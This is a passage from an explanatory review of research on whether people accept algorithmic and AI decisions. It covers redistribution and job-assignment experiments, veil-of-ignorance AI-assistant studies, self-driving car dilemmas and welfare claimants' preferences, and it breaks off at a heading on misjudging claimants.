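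Students who considered their topic favourable judged the process to be much fairer. This is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues' randomly assigned passes and fails, because the students rated how favourable their topic was after receiving it. A student who was already annoyed with the process might have marked down the topic too. An unwanted presentation topic is also a much smaller loss than a refused loan, and Esch and colleagues suggest that future experiments should include very unfavourable outcomes, where the decision-maker might still matter.

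These experiments also provide little evidence about whether people would challenge a verdict. Chao and Choi write that people are far less inclined to appeal when a negative decision comes from AI. But none of their participants could appeal. They rated how acceptable the decision was and how committed they felt to the employer, or played the game with the dots.

### Judging a stranger's case

If people rejected by a machine are no more resentful than people rejected by a human, the common belief that people find algorithms unfair must rest on other evidence. Some of it comes from experiments in which participants judge decisions about somebody else. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants the profiles of loan applicants, with an assessment of whether each would repay. The assessments were identical, but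 some participants believed that a statistical model had made them, and others that a human analyst had.

Participants considered the model less accurate, less fair and harder to understand than the analyst, and this difference appeared after they saw one wrong assessment. It grew when the errors were biased against women. Participants rated a model without this bias about the same as an analyst with it. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that people see decisions by machines as less fair than those by human judges. Their two experiments, with 7,651 participants, covered sentencing, bail and arbitration.

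Part of this distrust may depend on what people assume about a machine's abilities. In three preregistered experiments with 1,192 people in the UK, researchers tried to remove such assumptions by describing an algorithm and a human expert as equally capable. Participants imagined that one of them was making an investment or dating decision for them. They were more willing to accept the decision the more benefit it promised and the more control they kept over it, and they showed little general preference for the human. The benefit was only a forecast, so these experiments tested how people respond to a promising or unpromising decision before they know how it turns out. The review of 163 studies by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues does not show how people react to unfavourable decisions either, because its categories, perceived capability and the need for personal treatment, do not separate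 those decisions from favourable ones.

People may therefore think less of a machine than of a human when they judge a stranger's case, yet mind the machine's verdict no more than a human's, or even less, when the decision goes against them. This would be the reverse of approving in general and objecting in person. The evidence is still indirect, because the onlookers and the people who received unfavourable verdicts were different participants and mostly judged different kinds of decision. Mok's onlookers and some of Yalcin's applicants both considered loans, but the onlookers rated fairness and the applicants rated the company. A direct test would ask the same participants to rate a lender's algorithm on a stranger's application, and again after it had refused their own.

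## Experiments that question the same people before and after an outcome

Three research teams have come close to that test by questioning the same people before and after an outcome. Students in Germany chose whether a person or an algorithm would divide their earnings, and later rated the division. American workers gave their opinions on AI in government before and after an algorithm or a manager assigned them a job. British volunteers chose a rule for an AI assistant, saw what it did for them, and then chose again from a different position. The questions asked before and after the outcome mostly differ, so the answers are limited evidence of whether people changed their minds.

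### Choosing an algorithm, then rating its decisions

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) recruited 212 people, almost all of them students. Twenty acted as human decision-makers. The other 192 earned tokens in three tasks that represented luck, effort and talent. They could win 100 tokens on a coin toss, up to 200 by counting the zeros in two grids of digits under time pressure, and 100 by solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. Each kind of token was worth between one and six cents, but nobody learned the exact rates until the end.

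The researchers put these participants in pairs, showed them what both had earned, and said that a decision-maker would redistribute the tokens. For each kind of token, the decision-maker could leave the tokens where they were, split them evenly or give them all to one person. Each participant chose a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker. The human received a fixed fee and was told to "make a fair decision". The algorithm followed patterns in a survey about what was fair. For example, when one person had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, 76.48% of the 506 people surveyed would have left the tokens alone, so the algorithm did so with the same probability.

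If the members of a pair wanted different decision-makers, one was chosen at random. Participants made the choice six times, with different partners, before they saw any results. They then looked at the six decisions one by one and rated, on seven-point scales, how happy they were with each and how fair they thought it was.

Participants chose the algorithm in 63.6% of 1,152 decisions. The researchers had expected people to choose it mainly to avoid a biased human, so in some sessions they gave the human decision-makers a possible reason for bias. People sometimes favour strangers who share even a trivial taste. Everyone had picked a favourite from two paintings at the start, and in these sessions the pair and the decision-maker could see who had picked which. But participants chose the algorithm about as often when these preferences were visible (63.9%) as when they were hidden (63.3%).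 Those who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose the human.

By contrast, participants rated human decisions higher than algorithmic ones, by 0.25 points for satisfaction and 0.24 points for fairness. Chugunova and Luhan estimated these differences by comparing each person's ratings of the two kinds of decision, adjusting for how the tokens ended up. The standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of about 0.04 to 0.46 for satisfaction and 0 to 0.48 for fairness.

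Participants' own results made a bigger difference. Losing tokens overall lowered satisfaction by 0.52 points and perceived fairness by 0.90. It may also have removed the human's advantage. Among participants who had not lost tokens, satisfaction was 0.37 points higher when the human decided, while among those who had, the estimates imply almost no difference (−0.06). The evidence that the two groups differ is weak, but Yalcin and colleagues found a similar pattern among applicants, with only the successful ones caring who had decided.

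### Whether inconsistent decisions explain the lower ratings

The algorithm had a defect that could explain its lower ratings. It drew its decision separately for each kind of token, so the combined result sometimes followed no consistent principle. Most common views of fair division do follow a recognisable principle. Egalitarians share everything, libertarians share nothing, and meritocrats share the winnings from the coin toss but let people keep what they earned by effort or talent. The algorithm sometimes shared out the effort tokens and left the coin-toss winnings alone, which fits none of these views. Of the algorithm's decisions, 13% followed no consistent principle, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions.

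Participants disliked such decisions whoever made them. An inconsistent decision scored 0.78 points lower for satisfaction and 1.38 points lower for fairness, whereas departing from a participant's own idea of fairness made no clear difference to the fairness rating. Since the algorithm was inconsistent 10 percentage points more often, this defect should have lowered its average ratings by roughly:

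- satisfaction: 0.10 × 0.78 ≈ 0.08
- fairness: 0.10 × 1.38 ≈ 0.14

The gaps of 0.25 and 0.24 remained after Chugunova and Luhan adjusted for inconsistency. Inconsistency accounts for about a quarter of the total gap in satisfaction and a little over a third of the total gap in fairness. Their estimates suggest that a more sophisticated algorithm that made consistent decisions would remove only part of the drop in satisfaction, although they expect that it would probably overcome the drop.

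The remaining gap is not firmly established either. When the researchers also compared ratings between different people, the human's advantage fell to 0.18 points for satisfaction and 0.14 for fairness, neither statistically significant. An earlier working paper also called *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) summarised the result as equal fairness and lower satisfaction. All the human decisions came from 20 people, so the ratings may partly reflect how those 20 happened to divide money. The journal also printed a correction to the article (Public Choice, 2025). The estimates above come from the version published online in 2024, so their exact sizes are provisional.

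Even a firm gap would not show that individuals had reversed themselves. Suppose that 64 people slightly prefer the algorithm, by 0.2 points each, and 36 strongly prefer the human, by 1.05 points each. The algorithm wins the vote, and the human still has the higher average rating:

[(36 × 1.05) − (64 × 0.2)] ÷ 100 = 0.25

If that had happened in the experiment, however, people would have given higher ratings when they got the decision-maker they had chosen, and they did not (the differences were −0.02 points for satisfaction and 0.04 for fairness). People who had voted for the algorithm also seem to have thought slightly better of the human's decisions. Nobody asked them to vote again after they saw the results, so it is unknown whether they regretted their vote.

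### The same decision after its price is known

The working paper includes a smaller test in which the two questions do match. At the end of the experiment, the researchers drew one of the six rounds for payment and revealed what each kind of token was worth. Participants then rated the decision from that round again. The only new information they had was the amount in euros.

Average ratings of satisfaction fell by only 0.05 points and of fairness by 0.1, and people who had given high ratings the first time mostly did so again. But Chugunova and Luhan found that the more money participants turned out to have earned, the more they raised both ratings. Whether a human or an algorithm had decided made no difference to these revisions.

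Some revision of the fairness rating is reasonable. If one person kept 100 coin-toss tokens and the other kept 100 effort tokens, the division looked equal until participants learned that the first kind was worth one euro and the second six. A participant who cared only about equality would then think the division less fair, whichever share was hers. She would have no reason to think it fairer just because she had earned more. The upward revisions therefore look like self-interest, although the overall adjustment was small and participants mostly kept to their earlier view.

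Some participants did judge the decision's fairness separately from their own gain. One whose partner had lost effort and talent tokens wrote, "Even though I benefit from this, I do not feel this distribution is fair".

### A job assignment and opinions about government

A larger experiment followed people who, unlike the students, mostly had no particular reason to want an algorithm. It tested whether their own treatment by an algorithm would affect their opinions about using algorithms in government.

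In this experiment, researchers invited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk to do paid tasks in early 2023, and 1,502 completed the final survey. The first survey asked whether predictive algorithms should replace human officials in decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps, approving visas and placing street lights. Workers generally opposed this, particularly when the decision involved punishing someone. They were more open to algorithms that would help people, especially when the decision concerned a whole group or area.

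The researchers then offered two more jobs. One paid $1 for cataloguing short texts. The other paid $3 for rating comments and was described as suiting people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. Three days later, each worker was told which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had made the decision. Those who got the $1 job read that the decision-maker had judged them less suitable for the $3 job. In fact, the researchers had assigned both the job and the supposed decision-maker at random, and the two jobs involved exactly the same work. The researchers could therefore compare how well people worked under an algorithm and under a manager.

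Workers whose assignment came from the algorithm were less satisfied with it and put less effort into the task. They also seemed to classify the comments less accurately, though the evidence for that was weaker. But their opinions on AI in public policy were practically the same as those of workers who had a manager. Across the analyses, the estimated effect of having an algorithm as boss ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on the researchers' scale of support, and none was statistically significant. Support neither fell among workers who were denied the better job by an algorithm nor rose among those who were given it. The results were the same immediately after the task and several days later, when the workers answered what looked like an unrelated survey from another employer.

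Inattention is unlikely to be the reason. In the algorithm group, 73% of workers later identified the algorithm as the decision-maker, compared with 10% in the manager group. Many who wrote in to complain also mentioned the decision-maker. One objected that an algorithm did not know them personally, and another made much the same complaint about the manager.

The workers' opinions could also change with what they read. The comments they classified were expert predictions, and the researchers had randomly varied their topic (AI or fashion) and whether most were optimistic or pessimistic. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read optimistic predictions about AI became more supportive of its use in policy, by 0.043 to 0.045 on the same scale. That is more than four times the largest estimate for having an algorithm as boss. They were 12 percentage points more likely than people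 who had read nothing about AI to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Those who read pessimistic predictions about AI were 8 points less likely to support that use. Neither kind of prediction had much effect on opinions about using AI for parole or restraining orders.

This contrast fits the explanation that people change their minds when they learn something relevant. An expert's prediction that AI will be more accurate than people, or will discriminate, applies to decisions about food stamps. Being turned down for a $3 job has very little bearing on those decisions, so a worker who ignored the rejection when answering the policy questions was reasoning well.

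The same feature makes the experiment a weak test of the gap between endorsement and acceptance. The researchers did not ask beforehand whether an employer should use an algorithm to assign jobs, or afterwards whether this employer should keep doing so. A worker might have decided never to deal with that algorithm again and still given the same answers about parole and street lights. Most workers had also opposed the government uses from the start, so they had little approval to withdraw. This cannot fully explain the result, because workers who were treated well had plenty of room to become more favourable and did not.

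More than a third of the invited workers are missing from the final survey. The loss was also small, at $2. Someone refused a visa by an algorithm might see a closer connection between her own case and government policy.

### Choosing a rule without knowing one's place under it

The workers had no say in how the employer would assign the jobs. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, let participants choose the rule themselves and varied what they knew when they chose. The philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance means that people choose a rule without knowing their position under it.

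The researchers ran five online studies with 2,508 people in the UK and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Participants believed they were in a group with three other people, who were really computer programs. Each member harvested trees in their own field, and a bigger harvest earned a bigger bonus. The fields were randomly assigned, and some had more trees than others. An AI assistant could add to the harvest, and each participant chose whether its principle would be to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields, or to help the members who had started with the least.

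A control group knew their field before they chose, while participants behind the veil learned theirs only afterwards. The odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as in the control group in study 1, 2.6 times as high in study 2, and 2.2 times as high in study 3. In study 3, participants steered a figure around a virtual field for a minute instead of reading about the harvest.

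Behind the veil, each participant had the same chance of getting any field, so the maximising principle gave a larger expected harvest than helping the worst-off. Participants might still have chosen to help the worst-off because they feared getting the worst field or because they thought it fair. Weidinger and colleagues favour the fairness explanation. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But they gave their explanations after choosing and seeing the harvest. Anyone who has just told an assistant to help the disadvantaged is likely to mention fairness when asked why, so the 51.2% partly reflects the choice itself.

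Earlier experiments on dividing wealth offer some independent support. Weidinger and colleagues cite work by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, who found that people behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. Fear of one's own bad luck should be the same in both cases, so it should not explain the difference. Weidinger and colleagues also cite experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues in which people supported a compromise that guaranteed everyone a minimum and maximised beyond it. The harvesting game did not offer that option, so some people who chose to help the worst-off might have preferred the compromise.

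### Keeping a principle that no longer pays

After the harvest, the researchers asked participants to imagine another round in a new, randomly chosen field and to pick a principle again, this time knowing their position. The researchers were looking for reflective endorsement, which means choosing the same principle again after experiencing it and learning that it now works against one's interest. They therefore focused on people whose principle had helped them in the first round but would not in the next, such as someone who had a sparse field, told the assistant to help the worst-off, and then moved to a dense field.

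In study 2, 66% of the people in that position who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of the control group. The veil did not make people more loyal to whatever they had chosen, however. Of those who had picked the maximising principle in a dense field and then moved to a sparse one, only 29% from behind the veil and 33% of the control group kept it. Since there were only two principles, everyone who gave up the maximising principle switched to helping the worst-off. The results can therefore be set out as the share who chose to help the worst-off the second time:

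| First choice and new position | Behind the veil | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to help the worst-off, now in a dense field | 66% | 30% |
| Chose to maximise the harvest, now in a sparse field | 71% | 67% |

In the control group, this share was more than twice as high when helping the worst-off also served the participant's own interest. Among people who had first chosen behind the veil, it was about two-thirds or a little more in both cases.

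Part of the difference between 66% and 30% may come from who chose the principle. Suppose there are 100 people in sparse fields. Thirty always want to help the worst-off, and the other 70 want whatever benefits them. If they know their field, all 100 choose to help the worst-off, and only the 30 keep that principle after moving to a dense field. Behind the veil, the 30 still choose it, but the 70 have to guess. If 30 of the 70 also choose it, 60 people choose the principle and 30 keep it. The share of choosers who keep the principle rises from 30% to 50%, although the veil hasn't changed anyone's values.

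This sorting cannot easily explain the whole result. Weidinger and colleagues report that a majority behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. In the example, at least 50 people would then choose the principle and 30 would keep it, so the share keeping it could not exceed 60%. The same sorting should also have raised the rate at which people kept the maximising principle, but that rate did not rise. The veil therefore probably made some people care more about the worst-off, but the size of that effect is uncertain because this comparison included only 96 people from behind the veil.

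The order of the questions may also have contributed. Participants explained their first choice immediately before making the second, and someone who has just written that a principle is fair may not want to drop it. Among participants behind the veil, those who had mentioned fairness were indeed more likely to keep their principle. The second choice was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle.

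### The studies with null results

In Study 4, participants were truthfully told that the other members of their group were computer programs. People behind the veil still chose to help the worst-off more often than the control group did, but they were not significantly more likely to keep their principle when it stopped benefiting them (P = 0.21). Giving it up is easy to defend here, since no other person could gain from it.

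In study 5, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", but bar charts still showed participants how each principle would distribute the harvest. The veil made no significant difference to which principle participants first chose (P = 0.21) or to whether they kept it (P = 0.10). Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people may need a verbal description to reason about a principle effectively. If so, some of the effect in the other studies may depend on the phrase "most disadvantaged", which prompts people to think about fairness in a way that a bar chart does not.

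Both studies were small, with 213 and 196 people in the analysis, compared with 776 in study 2. They could have missed a moderate effect, so their non-significant results do not show that the veil had no effect. Study 1 was about as small, with 209 people, and found a large effect, but estimated it very imprecisely. The odds of keeping the principle were 8.6 times as high behind the veil, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 34.

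In study 3, the veil helped people keep their principle, but the researchers had to exclude 421 of the 707 participants from that test. Players differed in skill, so someone with a dense field could finish with the smallest harvest and reasonably consider herself the worst-off. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), an account for general readers by two members of the team, describes the preference for helping the worst-off as consistent across all five versions of the game. It does not mention that in the version without descriptions, the difference from the control group was not significant.

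### Why keeping a principle differs from accepting a verdict

A participant who keeps her principle in a dense field is still judging a general rule. She says that the assistant should help the people with the least, knowing that this no longer includes her. Endorsing a rule when it works against her is harder than endorsing it with nothing at stake. But no system has yet decided anything about her in the new round, so she has no verdict to accept or reject.

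People can object to a decision while still approving of how such decisions are made, or accept one without that approval. Suppose the assistant mistakes a sparse field for a dense one and passes it by. The person harvesting there can complain about the mistake without giving up her principle, as the wrongly refused benefit applicant can. The Mechanical Turk workers who got the $1 job did the work, but they may not have approved of how the employer had chosen.

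The harvesting game also left out most of what makes real verdicts hard to accept. The assistant followed its principle correctly, the participants had chosen that principle themselves, and the next round was imaginary. A benefit office, by contrast, makes mistakes, applies rules that its applicants did not choose, and withholds real money. The 66% who stood by a principle after their position changed therefore cannot be taken as the proportion who would accept an unfavourable decision made under it.

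None of the three teams asked people who had approved a system whether they would keep it after it had decided against them. The students voted on a decision-maker and then received its decisions, but they never voted again. The workers received a real refusal from a system, but they had not been asked beforehand about its use. The harvesters chose twice, but only imagined a loss in between.

The experiments show that personal stakes affect some judgements much more than others. The students rated a decision more highly the more money it brought them, but the workers' opinions about parole and food stamps did not change after their refusals. The harvesters' judgements depended heavily on what they knew when they first approved. Of those who chose to help the worst-off knowing that they were the worst-off themselves, 70% gave up the principle once it meant helping somebody else, compared with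 34% of those who chose it without knowing their position.

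## Surveys comparing approval in general with personal stakes

Surveys can measure how many people approve of automated decisions, and some also record what the same people would want for themselves. In the United States, few people approve of letting AI decide alone about individuals, so few can approve of such a system and later reject its verdict on them. That pattern can be common there only with other kinds of system.

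### Which automated decisions people approve of

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster access to a medical procedure. For each decision, 45% to 54% did not want AI to play any part. People were more willing to let it assist a human who made the final decision, with 34% allowing this for hiring and 26% for parole. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but the respondents were not a random sample. The figures may therefore be some points off, though probably not by enough that a majority would let AI decide alone.

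Of these adults, 72% had used a major AI tool, so unfamiliarity is not the main reason. Other polls had similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want their government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In a survey by The Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation, 75% of adults wanted companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that the AI does not discriminate.

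In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 44% of Americans expected AI to have good effects on medical care, compared with 24% on education and 23% on jobs (The Next Web, 2026). But someone who expects AI to improve medicine may be thinking of new drugs, and may not want software to decide who gets an operation first.

Few people in these polls could approve of AI decisions in general and then reject one about themselves, because few approved in the first place. Suppose an employer's AI rejects 100 applicants who share the views of the Rutgers sample, and all 100 object. Fewer than ten of them had approved of AI making such decisions alone. The rest had already opposed it or had never endorsed it.

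People can also be more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) asked about both effects over the next 20 years. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 16% expected a positive effect on society and 40% a negative one, while 23% expected a positive effect on their own lives and 31% a negative one. One reason could be that AI in people's own lives includes chatbots they choose to use, whereas AI in society includes decisions nobody can opt out of.

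Approval is higher for some narrower systems, such as the school-zone speed cameras that most Ontario drivers supported. The word "AI" may itself lower support. A respondent who wants no AI in lending might be content with a credit score, which is also an automated judgement. Researchers have to start with a rule that people like to find those who approve of it but don't want it applied to themselves.

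### Cars that would sacrifice their passenger

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan describe six online studies with American workers on Mechanical Turk. Participants read about a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal crash. In the main version, it could either drive into a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. A casualty-minimising car would take whichever course killed fewer people, while a self-protective car would always save its passenger.

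In study 1, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians (95% confidence interval 69% to 82%). In study 2, which had 451 participants, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

In study 3 (259 participants), some people imagined themselves alone in the car and others imagined a companion, such as a family member. Adding a family member lowered moral approval of the sacrifice, but the average stayed above the middle of the scale. Participants then rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median was 19 for the casualty-minimising car and only 50, about the middle of the scale, for the self-protective one.

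Study 4 compared these attitudes more carefully by having its 267 participants use the same scale for every question. They divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, based on how moral each one was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the participant's own. An algorithm that killed a pedestrian to save ten people received many points on all three questions. Participants were more willing to buy a car that would sacrifice a pedestrian to save ten people than one that would sacrifice its passenger.

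### Why these answers can be consistent

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma in Dawes's sense, like the tax audits that each firm wanted for all the others. An invented town shows how this works for cars. It has 100,000 residents, who all ride and walk about equally often. Each year, ten cars with one passenger each meet a group of ten pedestrians and must kill either the passenger or the group. If all the cars are self-protective, 100 pedestrians die. If all of them minimise casualties, ten passengers die. For one resident choosing a car, the yearly risk of dying in such a crash is:

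| Her car | Everyone else's cars | Her risk |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protective | Casualty-minimising | Almost none |
| Casualty-minimising | Casualty-minimising | 1 in 10,000 |
| Self-protective | Self-protective | 10 in 10,000 |
| Casualty-minimising | Self-protective | 11 in 10,000 |

A self-protective car lowers her risk by 1 in 10,000 whatever the others buy, but she is much safer in a town where every car minimises casualties than in one where none does. She can sincerely want everybody else to buy the casualty-minimising car, and even believe that everybody should, while preferring a self-protective one for herself. These preferences are consistent, though her neighbours may accuse her of taking advantage of them.

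But a social dilemma does not explain all of the results. A resident who compares the second row with the third should welcome a law that makes every car minimise casualties, because it would cut her own risk by nine-tenths. Bonnefon's participants mostly did not want such a law. The 376 people in study 5 gave the sacrifice a median moral rating of 70 out of 100, but their average support for enforcing it by law was below 50 in every version. Support was highest when an algorithm would save ten people, with a confidence interval from 33 to 46. A wish to benefit from other people's restraint cannot explain opposition to a law that would restrain everyone.

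Some participants may have admired self-sacrifice without thinking a government should compel it, just as someone can praise kidney donors and oppose compulsory donation. Others may have distrusted any government that decides whom a car should kill. Both groups would be objecting to the law for everyone, not demanding special treatment for themselves.

In study 6, the 393 participants' median likelihood of considering buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Self-interest is a better explanation for this result, because the law would apply only to self-driving cars, and a buyer who didn't want her car to sacrifice her could keep driving her old one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore increase deaths overall if it delayed the spread of cars that crash less often. They also caution that participants gave these opinions at the very start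 of a public debate and might change them.

### Reminding buyers that they are also pedestrians

Participants in these studies always imagined the crash from inside the car. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik objected that people who buy cars also walk, and tested whether mentioning both roles would close the gap. They ran three experiments with 300 people each. In the first, some participants read that they were the passenger in a car heading for ten pedestrians, while others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians. Everyone then divided an imaginary £50,000 between a car that would swerve, killing the passenger, and one that would stay on course.

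Participants who imagined being only the passenger assigned about £20,000 to the car that would swerve and £30,000 to the one that would not. Those who read about both roles assigned about £40,000 to the car that would swerve and £10,000 to the other. A second experiment produced nearly the same reversal. In a third, mentioning both roles also made people more willing to buy and ride in the car that would swerve than the one that would not.

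When the description didn't mention being a pedestrian, participants who read about a passenger called Sam assigned about £10,600 more to the car that would swerve than those who read about themselves as the passenger. When it mentioned both the passenger and pedestrian roles, it made no significant difference whether the person was Sam or the participant.

Martin and colleagues compare their description to a veil of ignorance, arguing that it removes self-interest from the choice by giving people an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. But the description stated no odds. A participant who thought she was equally likely to be any of the 11 people would have a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car swerved and a 10 in 11 chance if it did not. Self-interest alone would then favour swerving.

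Buying the car that swerves would not be in a resident's own interest, though, because a pedestrian's safety depends on what other people drive. In the invented town, a resident who buys the casualty-minimising car adds 1 in 10,000 to her own risk and gains almost nothing when she is on foot. Participants who assigned that car £40,000 may have treated the imaginary purchase as a vote on how all cars should behave. If so, the gap closed because the moral question and the purchase question meant nearly the same thing to them. A real buyer, who knows she is choosing only her own car, might still want the self-protective one.

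In a series of experiments in Germany, reported in Mayer (2022), *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas*, participants took the role of passenger or pedestrian and tended to want the car to protect people in that role. In every role, they also leaned towards saving the larger group. Mayer tested whether people who would sacrifice themselves were only trying to look good and found no sign of it, which gives some reassurance that the moral approval in Bonnefon's studies was sincere.

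### How much the crash rule matters to buyers

Asking about one fatal crash may exaggerate its importance. In an experiment reported in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), 1,032 South Koreans chose among self-driving cars that differed in whether they protected the driver or pedestrians, as well as in price, yearly probability of an accident, who was legally responsible for accidents, and whether the algorithm was personalised.

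Whom the car protected had no significant effect on the choices overall. People were much more likely to choose cars with a lower probability of accidents, and cars for which the manufacturer or software developer was responsible instead of the driver. Preferring a lower probability of accidents makes sense even for a buyer who cares only about her own survival, because most accidents do not force a choice between passenger and pedestrians. A car that rarely crashes may protect her better than one that crashes more often but always prioritizes her safety.

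The result does not show that Koreans are indifferent to the crash rule. Men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. If some buyers would pay extra for that protection and others would pay extra to avoid it, the two preferences could cancel out in the average.

It also does not refute Bonnefon and colleagues, who asked what people wanted once a deadly crash was certain. Together, the two experiments suggest that people have a preference about such crashes but may give it little weight when choosing a car. The difference between 19 and 50 is therefore a poor forecast of sales. All of these participants also chose between imaginary cars, without spending their own money or riding in the car afterwards. None had experienced a verdict, meaning a crash in which the car chose whom to save.

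### Supporting a technology and using it oneself

If personal risk makes people more cautious, the difference should appear for other technologies too. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) predicted that support for AI would exceed willingness to use it personally in every application they studied. They surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about self-driving vehicles, surgery by autonomous systems, automated defence against cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 4, with higher numbers meaning more support or willingness.

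The evidence supported the prediction for self-driving vehicles, cyber defence and surgery. In 2020, average support for self-driving vehicles was 2.41 and average willingness to ride in one was 2.19. The corresponding averages were 2.36 and 2.23 for cyber defence, and 2.37 and apparently 2.08 for surgery. The article seems to have swapped its 2018 and 2020 figures for willingness, but willingness was below support in both years either way.

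The prediction failed for weapons, where support was 2.03 and "use" was 2.31. But the "use" question measured support for using autonomous weapons in a military mission of high importance to national security, so respondents were not considering operating a weapon themselves or being its target. The higher figure shows that an important mission made the weapons more acceptable, but it does not measure the effect of personal stakes. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that the results largely support their hypothesis. A fairer summary is that two civilian technologies showed the expected gap, cyber defence showed a smaller one, and the weapons question did not test for it.

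Even the civilian questions differed in more than whose safety was at stake. For the question about support, respondents imagined that technology had advanced until cars needed little or no human input, and said whether they would support that development. Two questions later, they simply said how likely they would be to ride in an autonomous vehicle. Some may have pictured a perfected car for the first question and the cars of 2020 for the second. They could support the development and expect to ride once it was complete, but refuse to get into a prototype.

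The gap between supporting self-driving vehicles and being willing to ride in one also varied with use of ride-hailing apps. Horowitz and colleagues asked the 2020 respondents how often they had used apps such as Uber before the pandemic. Among the 564 who never had, 42% supported self-driving vehicles and 32% would ride in one. Among the 234 who had used the apps a few times a year, 63% supported the vehicles and 50% would ride. The gap disappeared among the 33 who used the apps a few times a week (64% for both), and among the 13 who used them almost every day, more would ride (85%) than supported the technology (62%). The last two groups are very small, and frequent users differ from others in age and where they live. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people who already let somebody else drive see less difference between approving of a driverless car and riding in one.

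People's general statements can differ from their choices even when they have nothing personal at stake. In a 2024 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson asked Americans to choose between pairs of human and algorithmic decision-makers for bail and loan decisions. Respondents called fairness a priority but gave it little weight when they chose. They may have cared more about other features, such as how many released defendants went on to commit crimes. They may also have found fairness harder to notice, since judging it meant comparing error rates for two racial groups. Self-interest is an unlikely reason, because respondents weren't choosing who would decide their own bail or loan.

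### People who claim benefits and people who do not

Research on the welfare system can compare people who actually differ in what they stand to lose. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, *Nature Communications*, 2025) reports three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants faced a choice like the one in the invented benefit office, with an AI system that is faster than human officials but wrongly refuses more people.

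The first study had 987 participants, chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. About 20% were claiming welfare benefits. Participants read that public servants took eight weeks on average to decide an application. The AI would be one to six weeks faster, but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more applicants. For each of the 36 combinations, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

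The researchers randomly assigned 506 participants, about half the total, to answer from their own point of view. On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. But claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide in all 36 combinations. The gap averaged 5.9 points, ranged from 0.3 to 12.8, and was widest when the AI was only slightly faster and only slightly less accurate. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), the earlier version of the article, states that the researchers did not preregister this study and that its results are exploratory.

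They did preregister the second study, which included 1,462 people in the UK, 48% of them claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. Public servants took four weeks to decide, and the AI was up to three weeks faster with up to 20% more wrongful rejections. Claimants were again less willing than other participants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.7 points. People would accept 5 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, about twice as many as in the US study. But a week was also twice as large a share of the waiting time, so the two samples valued speed similarly.

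When the AI was neither faster nor less accurate than public servants, British participants still slightly preferred humans, with an average score of 45.4. The difference of about six points between the groups is modest but not trivial, because it is larger than this average preference for humans.

### What an appeal route changed

The researchers told a random half of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant if they disagreed with the AI's decision. These participants believed that an appeal was possible, but their preferences did not differ significantly from those of participants who had read nothing about appeals (p = 0.21).

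In the benefit office example, appeals made the system much more attractive because they cut the loss from a wrongful refusal by three-quarters. An appeal that takes months or rarely succeeds would cut the loss by less, and participants may have expected that kind of appeal. Some participants who read nothing about appeals may also have assumed that a public benefit would allow them. The participants were choosing a system in advance, so research on how people who have lost respond to a chance to be heard addresses a different question.

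### Misjudging what claimants want

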